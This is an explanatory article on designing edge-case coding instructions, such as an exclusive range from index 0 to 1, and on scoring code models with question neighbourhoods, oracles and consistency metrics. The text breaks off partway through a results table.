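# Using edge-case programming instructions to test whether language models follow specifications or common patterns

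## What the test is for and what a reader needs to know first

An edge-case instruction is a coding request that contains an unusual convention, or a value at the limit of the allowed range, so that the correct program differs from the one programmers usually write. Testers give such requests to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to find out whether a model follows the text or reproduces common code. *Turbulence* (Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson, 2023), a collection of programming questions for testing code-writing models, includes a request for a Python function that takes a list of integers and returns all elements "from index 0 to index 1, both exclusive". The request excludes the elements at index (position) 0 and index 1, and there are none between them, so the function should always return an empty list.

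A programmer who wanted a function that always returns an empty list would write `return []` and would hardly describe it in terms of positions. In Python, the slice "from 0 to 1", written `[0:1]`, returns the first element. A model that follows the usual Python convention will therefore write a program that runs without an error but returns one element instead of none for any non-empty list.

### Positions, slices and ranges

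Python counts positions from 0. The University of Toronto's *Sequences Revisited* teaches this with the list `[10, 20, 30, 40]`, where 10 is at position 0 and 40 is at position 3. To select part of a list, a programmer writes a slice, which is the list's name followed by two positions in square brackets with a colon between them. The Python documentation defines the slice from i to j as every item whose position k satisfies i ≤ k < j. The slice includes the start position but not the end, so `[1:3]` of the Toronto list is `[20, 30]`. If no position satisfies the rule, the slice is empty and Python raises no error.

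Ordinary English is looser. "From index 1 to index 3" may or may not cover the two end points, and the writer has to say which. An inclusive range contains both end points, an exclusive range contains neither, and a half-open range contains only the first, as a Python slice does. Here are all three on the Toronto list, which the last column calls `lst`:

| Range | From index 1 to index 3 | From index 0 to index 1 | Slice for "from a to b" |
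|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | `[20, 30, 40]` | `[10, 20]` | `lst[a:b+1]` |
| Half-open | `[20, 30]` | `[10]` | `lst[a:b]` |
| Exclusive | `[30]` | `[]` | `lst[a+1:b]` |

On a long enough list, an inclusive range from a to b (with b larger than a) has b − a + 1 elements, a half-open range has b − a, and an exclusive range has b − a − 1. The exclusive range from 0 to 1 is therefore empty. These are the smallest two different end points, and an exclusive range between different end points is empty only when they are consecutive.

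The half-open convention became the usual one for good reasons. In *Why numbering should start at zero*, Edsger Dijkstra (1982) compared four ways of writing the numbers 2 to 12 (the three above, and one that excludes the start but includes the end). If a range includes exactly one of its end points, its length is the difference between its bounds, and neighbouring ranges share a bound. Dijkstra preferred to include the start, because otherwise a range that begins at the smallest natural number would need a lower bound below it. In *Why Python uses 0-based indexing*, Python's designer, Guido van Rossum (2013), recalled being drawn to half-open ranges for a similar reason. They let you cut a string into three parts at positions i and j by writing `a[:i]`, `a[i:j]` and `a[j:]`, without adding or subtracting 1.

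Dijkstra also cited experience with Mesa, a programming language from Xerox with a notation for each of the four conventions. Programmers kept making mistakes with the three conventions other than the one he preferred, and were eventually advised to avoid them. Dijkstra offered this evidence only "for what it is worth", but it is relevant here because it means that people also have trouble with exclusive ranges.

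### How a model comes to write code

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one. The model first learns these probabilities in pre-training, when developers run it on a huge amount of text and code and repeatedly adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Nothing in this stage teaches it to follow requests. *CodeBoost* (2025), a paper on training code models, describes what developers do after pre-training. Most commonly, they fine-tune the model on human instructions paired with full answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, a computer runs them, and the results determine which kinds of program the model becomes more likely to write.

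*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes fine-tuning as teaching a model to imitate the distribution of a dataset, and recommends reinforcement learning where the aim is code that verifiably works. Recent coding models get a lot of reinforcement learning. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pre-training followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, and the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for passing automatic tests, on tasks that include complex instructions. So a model of 2026 does more than continue text in the likeliest way.

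Training on test results may still have a weak spot for unusual instructions. Qwen's developers had internal models write several candidate tests for each task and kept the ones with the highest agreement. If most of those models misread an unusual rule in the same ordinary way, the surviving test would reward the misreading. This is conjecture, but it is one reason not to assume that such training removes a model's tendency to follow common practice.

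### Why a frequent pattern can compete with an explicit instruction

A correct solution to the Turbulence prompt is `return lst[1:1]`, while the wrong one that ordinary Python suggests is `return lst[0:1]`. The two are identical up to the opening bracket, after which the model has to produce either a 1 or a 0. The instruction mentions index 0 first and slices that begin at 0 are very common in existing code, which both make 0 more likely, while the words "both exclusive" make 1 more likely. The model's answer depends on how much those two words change the probabilities at that step.

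Experiments outside programming suggest that the pull toward common patterns is real. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that an improbable correct answer lowered language models' accuracy more than an improbable question did. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), tested o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message says, yet o1 decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answer was very probable text and 47% when it was very improbable. It also tended to use more tokens on the improbable ones. These figures are dated and come from a cipher rather than a program, but an empty list is a similarly improbable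 reply to a request for "all elements from" one position "to" another.

Later work on code describes the same kind of pull. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a study of small models, proposes that a model trained mostly on code gives the tokens of structured data, such as braces, quotation marks and colons, a high probability from the outset, while a model trained mostly on prose has to overcome a lower starting probability at every position. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) notes that a code model asked to sort a list will usually answer in Python, and will often use Python idioms even inside a Rust project unless the prompt names the language. According to the paper, the likely cause is the large share of Python in the training data.

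Habits can also come from fine-tuning. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that go against training conventions, includes requests for code without comments. These requests are hard for a model to follow because the people who prepare training answers favour thorough comments as good practice.

A habit is not in itself a fault. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* points out that a model has to choose somehow when a task can be done in many languages, and that the user's ability to change the default is what matters. The Turbulence prompt, by contrast, does not leave the model a choice of this kind.

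### Specification, default answer, unit test, temperature

A specification is a statement of what a program must do, and in these tests the model receives it in ordinary language. The default answer is the program that follows the most common convention, regardless of the instruction. For the Turbulence prompt, it is the program with `lst[0:1]`. That program would be correct if the instruction had asked for a half-open range, so a default answer is not necessarily wrong.

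This failure is easy to confuse with a more familiar kind of bug, in which the specification omits a case. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) collects examples of that kind. In one, a model had to write a function that splits a sum of money into n parts. The function returned an empty list when n was 0, but the full rules called for an error. The task description had left that case out. The Turbulence prompt does state the rule, so a model that returns the first element has failed to apply a rule it was given.

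Testers detect such failures with unit tests, which are short pieces of code that run a function on a chosen input and compare the result with the one the specification requires. For the prompt above, a unit test could pass in `[10, 20, 30, 40]` and check that the function returns `[]`; the default answer returns `[10]` and fails. For a different question, a unit test from Turbulence passes a list of odd numbers to a function that should sum the even numbers in a list, and checks that it returns 0.

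Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 1, the software draws tokens with the probabilities the model assigned. At any other positive temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so low temperatures increase any lead the most likely token has. Suppose a model gives the wrong 0 a probability of 60% and the correct 1 a probability of 40%. At temperature 1, it writes the correct program 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5, this falls to about 31%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so the correct program should never appear.

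The same model can therefore look fairly competent or incompetent depending on its temperature setting, and one answer at an ordinary temperature is weak evidence either way. Honarvar and colleagues ran every question five times at temperature 0 and five times at each model's default temperature. Answers occasionally varied even at 0, which they attributed to causes such as the order of operations on graphics processors and limited numerical precision.

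### Why write a prompt that nobody would write?

Honarvar and colleagues concede that a human developer is unlikely to write the "both exclusive" prompt, but they give two reasons for including it. One is that they want to know whether language models can genuinely reason, and they hold that this ability should extend from standard problems to edge cases "that deviate from common patterns". A model's performance on material unlike its training data indicates how far it has learned something general. We would expect a model that reasons to succeed on unusual cases, but failure does not prove that a model cannot reason, since the Mesa programmers could reason and still made mistakes.

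Their other reason is practical: software increasingly writes prompts for language models, for instance in code editors, and a prompt may reach the model without anyone reading it first. A program that fills in the two ends of a range could therefore produce a request as strange as "from 0 to 1, both exclusive". This is plausible, but Honarvar and colleagues give no figures on how often such prompts occur. They also acknowledge that in practical tasks the user of the function would usually supply the values, whereas Turbulence writes them into the question. An editor would more likely request a function that accepts any start and any end. The practical reason is thus stronger for unusual instructions in general than for this particular one. *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, an extended version of the study by Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson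 with 22 models, repeats both reasons unchanged.

### Following the text and reasoning about it

Testers use edge-case instructions to find out whether a model does what the text says and whether it reasons. These two questions correspond fairly well to the two reasons for the prompt. A company whose software generates prompts needs code that matches the instruction and may not care how the model arrives at it, while someone interested in machine reasoning cares a great deal about how it does so.

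A model can reason well and still fail to follow instructions. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) tested reasoning models on questions with unusual conditions and found that models capable of following the conditions reverted to familiar reasoning instead. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) measured how well models followed instructions in mathematics. It reported that common training methods that improved reasoning made models worse at following instructions, while limiting the length of the reasoning made them better at it but lowered accuracy. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) studied 15 models and found that explicit reasoning before the answer could reduce how often they met the user's constraints.

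Models sometimes seem to go wrong when they first read a problem. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) reports that a fixed hint in the prompt substantially raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems with altered conditions. A hint adds no mathematical skill, so the model could presumably already do the calculations. The study also found that hints were not enough when the reasoning went wrong later.

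A model can also follow the specification without much reasoning. It may have seen the phrase "both exclusive" often enough to associate it with the recipe `lst[a+1:b]`. It then puts in 0 and 1, writes `lst[1:1]`, and passes without working out that the range is empty. A model that did work this out might write the same line. For evidence about reasoning, Honarvar and colleagues therefore rely more on asking one question with many values than on any single prompt. They find it implausible that a model that truly reasons could add up the even numbers between most pairs of positions but fail for, say, positions 100 and 200.

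## Writing an instruction whose correct answer differs from the usual one

Before testers can ask one question with many values, they need a question worth asking. For an edge-case instruction, the work has four steps:

1. Choose an unusual convention, a value at the limit of the allowed range, or both.
2. Write down the default answers that a model might fall back on, as programs that run.
3. State the rule in words that allow only one reading.
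4. Find inputs on which the specified program and each default answer return different results.

An instruction that looks tricky after the first step still needs checking. A wrong program may pass its tests, and sometimes the program that the tester expected to be wrong is correct.

### Boundary values and unusual conventions

The Turbulence prompt is unusual because it uses a convention that Python programmers seldom use, "both exclusive", and because its indices, 0 and 1, are boundary values. A tester can vary one without the other. "From index 3 to index 8, both exclusive" keeps the convention but drops the boundary values, while "from index 0 to index 0, including the start but not the end" keeps a boundary value but follows Python's own rule, under which the range is empty.

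For ranges, the boundary values worth trying are those that give an empty range, a range with one element, or a range that starts at 0. With both ends excluded, 0 to 1 is empty and 0 to 2 contains only the element at index 1. As Dijkstra pointed out in *Why numbering should start at zero*, a range that starts at 0 and includes its upper bound is empty only when that bound is −1. A tester who wants an empty range there without using negative positions or a start greater than the end has to exclude the upper bound.

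An instruction can also ask for a function that takes its arguments in an unexpected order, takes a length where programmers expect an end position, counts from 1, or sorts in descending order where ascending is usual. These are all reasonable conventions. Dijkstra complained that FORTRAN subscripts always started at 1 and that ALGOL 60 and Pascal had adopted inclusive ranges. A model's training data probably includes such conventions, but not often in Python. Some researchers go further and change the rules of the programming language itself.

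Keeping the two kinds apart helps because failures on them suggest different faults. A model that handles "3 to 8, both exclusive" but fails on "0 to 1, both exclusive" can apply the convention, so its failure has something to do with the values. A model that fails on both may not have applied the convention at all.

Studies of faulty code make a similar distinction. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, sorted 5,072 bugs in code written by seven models from 2023 and 2024. The most common type was misunderstanding and logic errors. Within that type, missing checks for corner cases made up 54.4% of the errors on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, and 30.1% on MBPP+, a set of introductory ones. A separate label covered cases where a model misunderstood a concept defined in the problem description, which is closer to missing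 an unusual convention.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM-based Competitive Program Generation*, did something similar with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on 80 problems from programming contests held in 2024. Boundary errors made up 15.5% of the total, and misunderstood requirements made up 10.6%. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current model fails. The results suggest that boundary values cause trouble under ordinary rules too, since the problems came from standard benchmarks and contests and were not written to go against habit.

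### Finding inputs on which the programs disagree

A discriminating input makes the specified program and a default answer give different outputs. To find one, the tester has to write out the default answers and run them. For "from index 0 to index 1, both exclusive", the obvious defaults are Python's half-open range and the inclusive range, which is how many people would read "from 0 to 1" in ordinary English. The table below compares the specified program with these two defaults on the list `[7, 4, 9]`. In the last two columns, the function adds up the even numbers in the range instead of returning its elements.

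| Reading | Slice | Elements of `[7, 4, 9]` | Even sum on `[7, 4, 9]` | Even sum on `[8, 4, 9]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both exclusive (specified) | `lst[1:1]` | `[]` | 0 | 0 |
| Half-open | `lst[0:1]` | `[7]` | 0 | 8 |
| Inclusive | `lst[0:2]` | `[7, 4]` | 4 | 12 |

The list `[7, 4, 9]` distinguishes all three programs when the task is to return the elements, but it doesn't reveal the half-open mistake when the task is to sum the even numbers. The half-open program wrongly includes the 7, but because 7 is odd, the program still returns 0, as specified. Changing the first element to 8 reveals the mistake.

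The half-open program differs from the specified one only in that it also reads the first element, so a list can expose it only if that element is even and not 0. The inclusive program reads the first two elements, and their values can cancel. On `[8, -8, 9]` it adds 8 and −8 and returns 0, which is the specified answer, while the half-open program returns 8. A list that exposes one default answer may therefore miss another, so the tester should check each default separately.

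Random lists solve most of this problem. If odd and even numbers are equally likely, about half of all random lists start with an even number, and the chance that ten such lists all miss the half-open mistake is about 1 in 1,000. Tests written by hand are riskier, because people choose them for other reasons. For example, Honarvar and colleagues wrote a test for their even-sum question that uses a list of only odd numbers. It catches a function that fails to exclude odd numbers, but it cannot detect a wrong range, because the even numbers in every range of that list sum to 0. Used alone, the test would pass every program in the table. This does no harm in Turbulence, where the function must also pass other tests and agree with a correct solution on random inputs.

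The empty list is also a popular test input because it often breaks programs, but it fails here because all three slices return `[]`. The one-element list `[7]` is slightly more useful. The specified program returns `[]`, while the half-open and inclusive programs both return `[7]`, because Python cuts a slice short when the list runs out. Quansight Labs' *Slices*, a guide to Python's slicing rules, warns that for this reason programmers cannot rely on an error message to reveal a slice that is too long. Testers can use `[7]` to detect that the model went wrong, but they need a list of at least two elements to tell which convention it used.

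### When the order of the arguments makes no difference

Argument order is harder to test than it looks. Suppose the instruction asks for a function `clamp(hi, lo, x)` that keeps a number `x` within two limits, returning `lo` if `x` is below `lo`, `hi` if `x` is above `hi`, and `x` otherwise. Programmers usually put the number first, as in `clamp(x, lo, hi)`, so the default answer uses that order.

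The call `clamp(10, 0, 12)` returns 10 in both the stated and the usual argument order, so it can't show which order a model used. In the stated order, the upper limit is 10, the lower limit is 0 and x is 12, so the function lowers x to 10. In the usual order, x is 10, which is already within the limits of 0 and 12.

The call `clamp(10, 0, -3)` looks better. In the stated order, x is −3, so the function raises it to the lower limit and returns 0. In the usual order, x is 10, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is −3, so a function written as `min(hi, max(lo, x))` returns −3 rather than 0.

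But an upper limit below the lower limit makes no sense, and what a function does with it depends on how the programmer happened to write it. Another natural way to write the same function is `max(lo, min(x, hi))`. With the usual argument order, this version returns 0 for `clamp(10, 0, -3)`, which is the specified answer. No other call would expose it either. The stated order and the usual order differ only in that `hi` and `x` have changed places, and in this version both stand inside `min`, where their order does not matter. A model that writes

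`def clamp(x, lo, hi): return max(lo, min(x, hi))`

has apparently ignored the instruction about order, and yet its function returns the right result for every call with sensible limits. A test that looks only at outputs cannot fail this program, and it should not, since the program does what the specification requires.

Even against the first version, most calls don't distinguish the two functions. Whenever both readings give a lower limit no greater than the upper one, both functions return the middle of the three numbers, which is the same in any order. Their results can differ only when the third number is smaller than the second.

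The remedy is to change the instruction. If it asks for `clamp(lo, hi, x)`, the call `clamp(0, 10, -3)` should return 0. A function that takes the arguments in the usual order sets x to 0, the lower limit to 10 and the upper limit to −3. The first version then returns −3 and the second returns 10, so the call exposes both. Before settling on an instruction, it therefore helps to write the default answer in each way a programmer plausibly might.

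### Other conventions and their blind spots

Each unusual convention gives the same result as the usual one on some inputs. For three of these conventions, the table gives one such input and one where the results differ. Where the last two columns give two results, the specified one comes first.

| Stated convention | Default answer | Programs agree | Programs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments are a start position and a length | Takes the length for an end position | `[7, 4, 9]`, start 0, length 2: both `[7, 4]` | `[7, 4, 9]`, start 1, length 2: `[4, 9]`, `[4]` |
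| Positions count from 1, both ends inclusive | Counts from 0, both ends inclusive | `[7, 7, 7]`, positions 1 to 2: both `[7, 7]` | `[7, 4, 9]`, positions 1 to 2: `[7, 4]`, `[4, 9]` |
| Sort from largest to smallest and return the item at index 1 | Sorts from smallest to largest | `[7, 4, 9]`: both 7 | `[7, 4, 9, 2]`: 7, 4 |

A start at 0 is a good boundary value for testing an exclusive range, but it can't test the length convention, because a range of length n that starts at 0 also ends at n. A list that is too short can hide the same mistake. On `[7, 4]`, with start 1 and length 2, the correct slice runs past the end of the list, so both programs return `[4]`. In the sorting example, a list of three hides the sort direction because the middle item is the same from either end.

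These examples are small enough to check by hand, but it is safer to run the programs on a few hundred random inputs and count how often they disagree. If they never disagree, either the inputs are badly chosen or, as with `clamp`, the default answer is correct.

### When the general rule already covers the special case

Even when an instruction is clear and its inputs are good, a model may be able to answer correctly without treating the case as unusual. For example, the general code for an exclusive range between positions p1 and p2, `lst[p1+1:p2]`, already returns the empty list when p1 is 0 and p2 is 1, with no extra code.

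The recipe also works for stranger values. For "from index 3 to index 3, both exclusive", it gives `lst[4:3]`, which is also empty, even though its start is past its end. A loop over `range(p1+1, p2)` likewise never runs. The even-sum version needs no special treatment either, since Python's `sum` of an empty list is 0.

A tester can make the special case matter by changing the operation. Suppose the function has to return the largest element in the range, or `None` if the range is empty. `max(lst[p1+1:p2])` works for "from index 3 to index 8" on a long enough list, but it raises an error for "from index 0 to index 1" because an empty list has no largest element. A correct program therefore has to handle the empty range separately. Asking for the average or the first element would work too. Dou and colleagues give an example of this kind of failure, a function for rotating a list that crashes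 when the list is empty because it computes a remainder after dividing by the list's length.

Another option is to choose values for which the usual recipe gives a wrong answer. In Python, negative positions count from the end of the list, so −1 is the last element. Suppose the instruction explains this and asks for the elements "from index −3 to index −1, both inclusive". On `[7, 4, 9, 2]` the answer is `[4, 9, 2]`. The usual recipe for inclusive ranges is `lst[p1:p2+1]`, which here becomes `lst[-3:0]`. The 0 refers to the front of the list, so the slice is empty. Quansight Labs describe this as a discontinuity in the definition of a slice and warn that it causes bugs when programmers calculate positions by adding or subtracting. Honarvar and colleagues do not allow negative values in their even-sum question, so it avoids this problem.

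Both changes make failures harder to diagnose. A model that fails on `lst[-3:0]` may have interpreted the instruction correctly but mishandled a quirk of Python slicing. Failures on the original prompt have fewer possible explanations, though a model can more easily pass it without reasoning about the instruction.

### Making sure that only one answer is right

If an instruction can be read in two ways, a model may fail the test despite following a valid reading, so the failure is not evidence that it ignored the instruction. Honarvar and colleagues consider it unfair to penalise a model in such a case, and suggest that the question's designer either state the rule precisely or leave the disputed inputs out of the tests.

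Their even-sum question illustrates both. It asks for the sum of all even integers "from index 1 to index 8, both inclusive", where "both inclusive" specifies that the end points count. They say the designer could instead omit those two words and never test with an even number at index 1 or index 8. Including or excluding the end points would then not change the sum, so a program that follows any of the readings would pass.

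The same thing works on the short list used earlier. The instruction can be to sum the even numbers in `[7, 4, 9]` "from index 0 to index 2", without specifying whether the endpoints are included. The even numbers sum to 4 whether the range is inclusive (7, 4 and 9), half-open (7 and 4) or exclusive (only 4).

A test of whether a model follows an unusual convention, however, has to state that convention rather than leave out the disputed inputs, because only those inputs show which convention the model followed. Without them, the test is fair but no longer checks the convention, though it can still check something else, such as whether the function ignores odd numbers. Sometimes almost nothing is left to test. If the function has to return the elements themselves, some readings include the element at a given end of the range and others don't, so the readings agree only on lists too short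 to reach the range.

The instruction "from 0 to 1, exclusive" is ambiguous because many programmers use "exclusive" for the end alone, which would make the half-open answer defensible. The word "both" removes the ambiguity. Dijkstra avoided the problem by writing ranges as inequalities, and a tester can do the same by asking for "every element whose index i satisfies 0 < i < 1". This wording is hard to misread, but it also makes it more obvious that the range is empty, so the question is probably easier.

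A function's name can help or mislead the model. The Turbulence prompt asks for a function named `all_ints_exclusive`, and the function name in the even-sum question contains `inclusive`. The convention therefore appears twice in the instruction, and the model must repeat it in the function's name before it writes the slice. This makes it harder to attribute a wrong answer to a single overlooked word. A name like `clamp` has the opposite effect because it suggests the usual argument order. Both kinds of name are legitimate, but they do not make the questions equally hard.

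Adding an example to the instruction can also remove an ambiguity, but only if the example is a discriminating input, one for which the competing readings give different outputs. One problem in the collection of Dou and colleagues asks for a function that turns a tuple (a fixed sequence) of positive integers into a single integer, and gives the example that (1, 2, 3) becomes 123. The expected solution joins the numbers as text. The model instead multiplied its running result by 10 and added the next number, which also gives 123. Both programs return 123 for (12, 3) as well, but for (1, 23) the first returns 123 and the second returns 33. Dou and colleagues count this as a misunderstanding by the model, which seems a little harsh, since neither the sentence nor the example specifies what should happen to a number with two digits.

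An example in an edge-case instruction should use ordinary values. A tester could add that "from index 1 to index 4, both exclusive" means the elements at positions 2 and 3. This rules out the half-open and inclusive readings without revealing the answer for the range from 0 to 1. The example also makes the test easier, and some models may copy its pattern without attending to the rule. Dou and colleagues have a label for programs that models wrote only to fit the examples in the problem description.

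The instruction also needs limits on its values. An exclusive range "from index 8 to index 1" could mean an empty list, the elements between the two positions in reverse order, or a mistake in the prompt. Honarvar and colleagues exclude such cases by attaching a constraint to each question. However, their paper gives inconsistent constraints for the even-sum question. It first allows any two positions from 0 upwards as long as the second is not smaller than the first, but later requires both to be greater than 0. The difference hardly matters for most purposes, but the later constraint rules out questions about ranges that start at 0.

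People are bad at spotting ambiguity in their own sentences, so others should try the questions first. Honarvar and colleagues had two experienced Python programmers each solve one version of all 60 questions, then examined every case in which a programmer's solution disagreed with the tests. The researchers reworded 10 questions and corrected the tests for another 10 cases. So when a competent person's solution to an edge-case question fails the tests, the tests are about as likely to be at fault as the wording.

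The models' results can also suggest that a question is badly worded. Dou and colleagues set aside failures caused by incomplete or ambiguous problem descriptions, and on APPS+, their hardest set of problems, the share was 0.8% for each of the seven models, strong and weak alike. When every model fails a question, the tester should reread it before drawing conclusions about the models. A shared failure doesn't prove that the wording is bad, because a strong habit could also mislead every model, and edge-case instructions are meant to provoke such failures. Someone who hasn't seen the instruction before can usually tell whether the wording is at fault, provided that they read the version with the boundary values. A programmer who has solved "from index 3 to index 8, both exclusive" has shown that the convention is clear, but might still suspect a typing error when the values are 0 and 1.

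## Turning one instruction into a scored family of questions

A single wrong answer to the "both exclusive" prompt may come from a missed convention, trouble with the values 0 and 1, or chance in sampling. A single correct answer is just as hard to interpret. To separate the possible causes, a tester has to repeat the question with other values and run each version several times.

Many evaluations run each task only once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran AI agents ten times on each of 500 tasks, notes that related work often reports only first-attempt success rates, and too often from a single run.

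### Templates, constraints and neighbourhoods

Honarvar and colleagues start from a question template, which is a programming task with blanks for one or more values. For the prompt above, the template would ask for all elements "from index p1 to index p2, both exclusive". Each blank has a set of permitted values, and the template's constraint rules out senseless combinations. Filling in the blanks gives a question instance. The question neighbourhood is the set of all instances that the constraint allows. In symbols, if the blanks of template T take values from the sets V₁ to Vₙ and C is the constraint, the neighbourhood is

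{ T(v₁, …, vₙ) : each vᵢ is in Vᵢ and C(v₁, …, vₙ) holds }.

Most of these neighbourhoods are infinite in theory, so Turbulence limits numbers to three digits and strings to single characters. It has 60 templates with 100 instances each, or 6,000 questions. For a few templates, the designers picked some values by hand to cover edge cases, and a program drew the rest at random. Every model received the same instances.

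The hand-picked values matter because random drawing rarely produces a boundary case. There are 500,500 ways to choose a start and an end between 0 and 999 with the end not before the start, and the two positions are consecutive in only 999 of them. If a tester drew 100 of these pairs uniformly at random, the sample would contain no consecutive pair about 82% of the time, so a model that failed on every consecutive pair and nothing else would usually get a perfect score. The exact figure depends on how the tester draws the values, but a tester who cares about empty ranges should include some deliberately.

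The instances in a neighbourhood have almost the same wording but require different programs. Many other robustness tests rephrase a question without changing its answer. A model that always wrote the same program could pass a rephrasing test but would fail on most of the instances in a neighbourhood.

### Where the idea came from

The inspiration was a method for testing software that processes ordinary language. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) took questions from ten existing test collections and made small edits, most of which changed the right answer. One original question asks whether a sentence about two chow dogs facing each other is true of a pair of photographs. The sentence is true, but it becomes false if "chow dogs" is changed to "cats" or "two" to "three". A group of such similar questions is called a contrast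 set. The researchers suspected that models did well on the original questions by using shortcuts that worked only because the collections had gaps.

Besides accuracy, the paper reports contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model answers every question correctly. On the photograph questions, one model had 76.4% accuracy on the originals and 61.1% on the edited versions, and it answered every question correctly in only 30.1% of the sets.

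Their grammar test is more relevant here. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The program under test got both versions right in only 17.3% of the sets. Gardner and colleagues concluded that it almost always attached the phrase to the same one of the two words, regardless of the rest of the sentence. A tester who used only one version of each sentence could easily have missed this, because that word is sometimes the right one.

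To check whether the edited questions were simply harder, members of the research team who had not written the edits answered questions from four of the collections. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points, while the models' scores on the same collections fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points. Extra difficulty therefore explains at most part of the models' drop.

Gardner and colleagues made their edits by hand, taking one to three minutes per edit for most collections, and their sets contained about one to five questions on average. They doubted that the important edits could be automated, because a program that changed a question and supplied the new answer would usually need to be able to do the task already. Programming questions largely avoid this problem. The designer writes one correct solution with the same blanks as the question, and that solution gives the right output whatever values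 fill the blanks.

### How the oracle judges a program

Turbulence checks each returned program with a test oracle, which accepts the program as correct only if it passes three stages. First, the answer must be valid Python and contain a function with the requested name and number of arguments. The oracle then runs a fixed set of unit tests, whose blanks are filled with the same values as the question's. Finally, it runs the program on random inputs alongside a model solution (a correct program written by the designers) and rejects the program if the outputs ever differ. For the "both exclusive" template, the model solution could be `return lst[p1+1:p2]`.

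Averaged over all models and temperature settings, 35.3% of responses failed at least one check, and 6.9% passed the fixed tests but failed the random comparison. The fixed tests alone would have missed about a fifth of the wrong programs. Formatting had little effect on the scores, since only about 0.4% of responses had a missing function, a wrong name or a wrong number of arguments.

Random inputs still have to suit the values in the question. For "from index 100 to index 200, both exclusive", the generator has to produce lists with more than 100 elements, or the comparison cannot expose a wrong range.

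The oracle also rejects programs that run out of time or memory, which can make a model look confused by particular values when it is not. One template asks for the number of subsets of a given size. When that size was above 60, most models wrote programs that used far too much time or memory. One program, for subsets of size 90, counted the subsets by building them all in memory, which is logically correct for every size but practical only for some. Python has a function that calculates the number directly.

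A mistake in a template or an oracle is more serious than one in a single question because it affects up to 100 instances. After two programmers checked the questions, 10 oracles, a sixth of the total, needed correcting. Each programmer solved only one instance of each template, so the check could easily have missed an oracle that fails only on boundary values. Honarvar and colleagues accept that some errors may remain.

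### The three scores

Let M be the number of instances in a neighbourhood, R the number of times the tester asks each one, and cᵢ the number of correct programs for instance i. Turbulence uses M = 100 and R = 5. Honarvar and colleagues define three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- accuracy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_M) / (M × R)
- correctness potential = (number of instances with cᵢ ≥ 1) / M
- consistent correctness = (number of instances with cᵢ = R) / M

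Accuracy is the share of all programs that are correct. Correctness potential is the share of instances that the model solves at least once, and consistent correctness is the share that it solves every time. Here are two models that each answer four instances five times:

| Correct programs per instance | Accuracy | Correctness potential | Consistent correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 0 | 15/20 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
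| 4, 4, 4, 3 | 15/20 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1 | 0/4 = 0 |

The models have the same accuracy but different problems. The first is reliable on every instance but one, and if that instance is the range from 0 to 1, the tester has found the failure the prompt was meant to detect. The second is unreliable on all the instances, with no obvious trouble with any particular values.

Real models can differ in the same way. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of AI on auditing tasks, ran each model eight times on each task. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both succeeded in 29% of runs, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in all eight runs on 16% of the tasks, and Kimi K3 on almost none.

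### What pass@k leaves out

The usual measure for code-writing models is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has answered a question n times and c of its programs were correct, the standard estimate, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked from the n are all wrong.

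For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, so both models in the table average 0.75. For k = 5, the first gets 0.75 and the second gets 1. This separates them, but it gives the erratic model the same score as a model that solved every instance every time.

Honarvar and colleagues object that pass@k shows neither consistency nor how performance varies across related questions. They are right about consistency, but if a tester averages over one neighbourhood, pass@1 is the accuracy score, and pass@k with k equal to the number of runs is the correctness-potential score. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, estimated as C(c, k) / C(n, k). When k equals the number of runs, pass^k is the consistent-correctness score. With k = 2, the first model in the table gets 0.75 on both measures, while the second gets 0.975 on pass@k and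 0.525 on pass^k.

Turbulence mainly adds the set of questions it averages over. The questions in a neighbourhood differ only in their values, so a score of 0 out of 5 among many 5s needs an explanation. In a collection of unrelated tasks, the same score may only mean that the task is hard.

Newer models are still inconsistent. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests agents on software engineering tasks, measures how often an agent succeeds in at least one of three runs and how often it succeeds in all three. The first rate is two to three times the second.

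### Four kinds of result

Honarvar and colleagues also sort each model's results on each neighbourhood into four categories:

| Category | Condition | Example with four instances |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect success | Every program is correct | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Perfect failure | No program is correct | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Stochastic failure | Some programs are wrong, but the model solves every instance at least once | 4, 4, 4, 3 |
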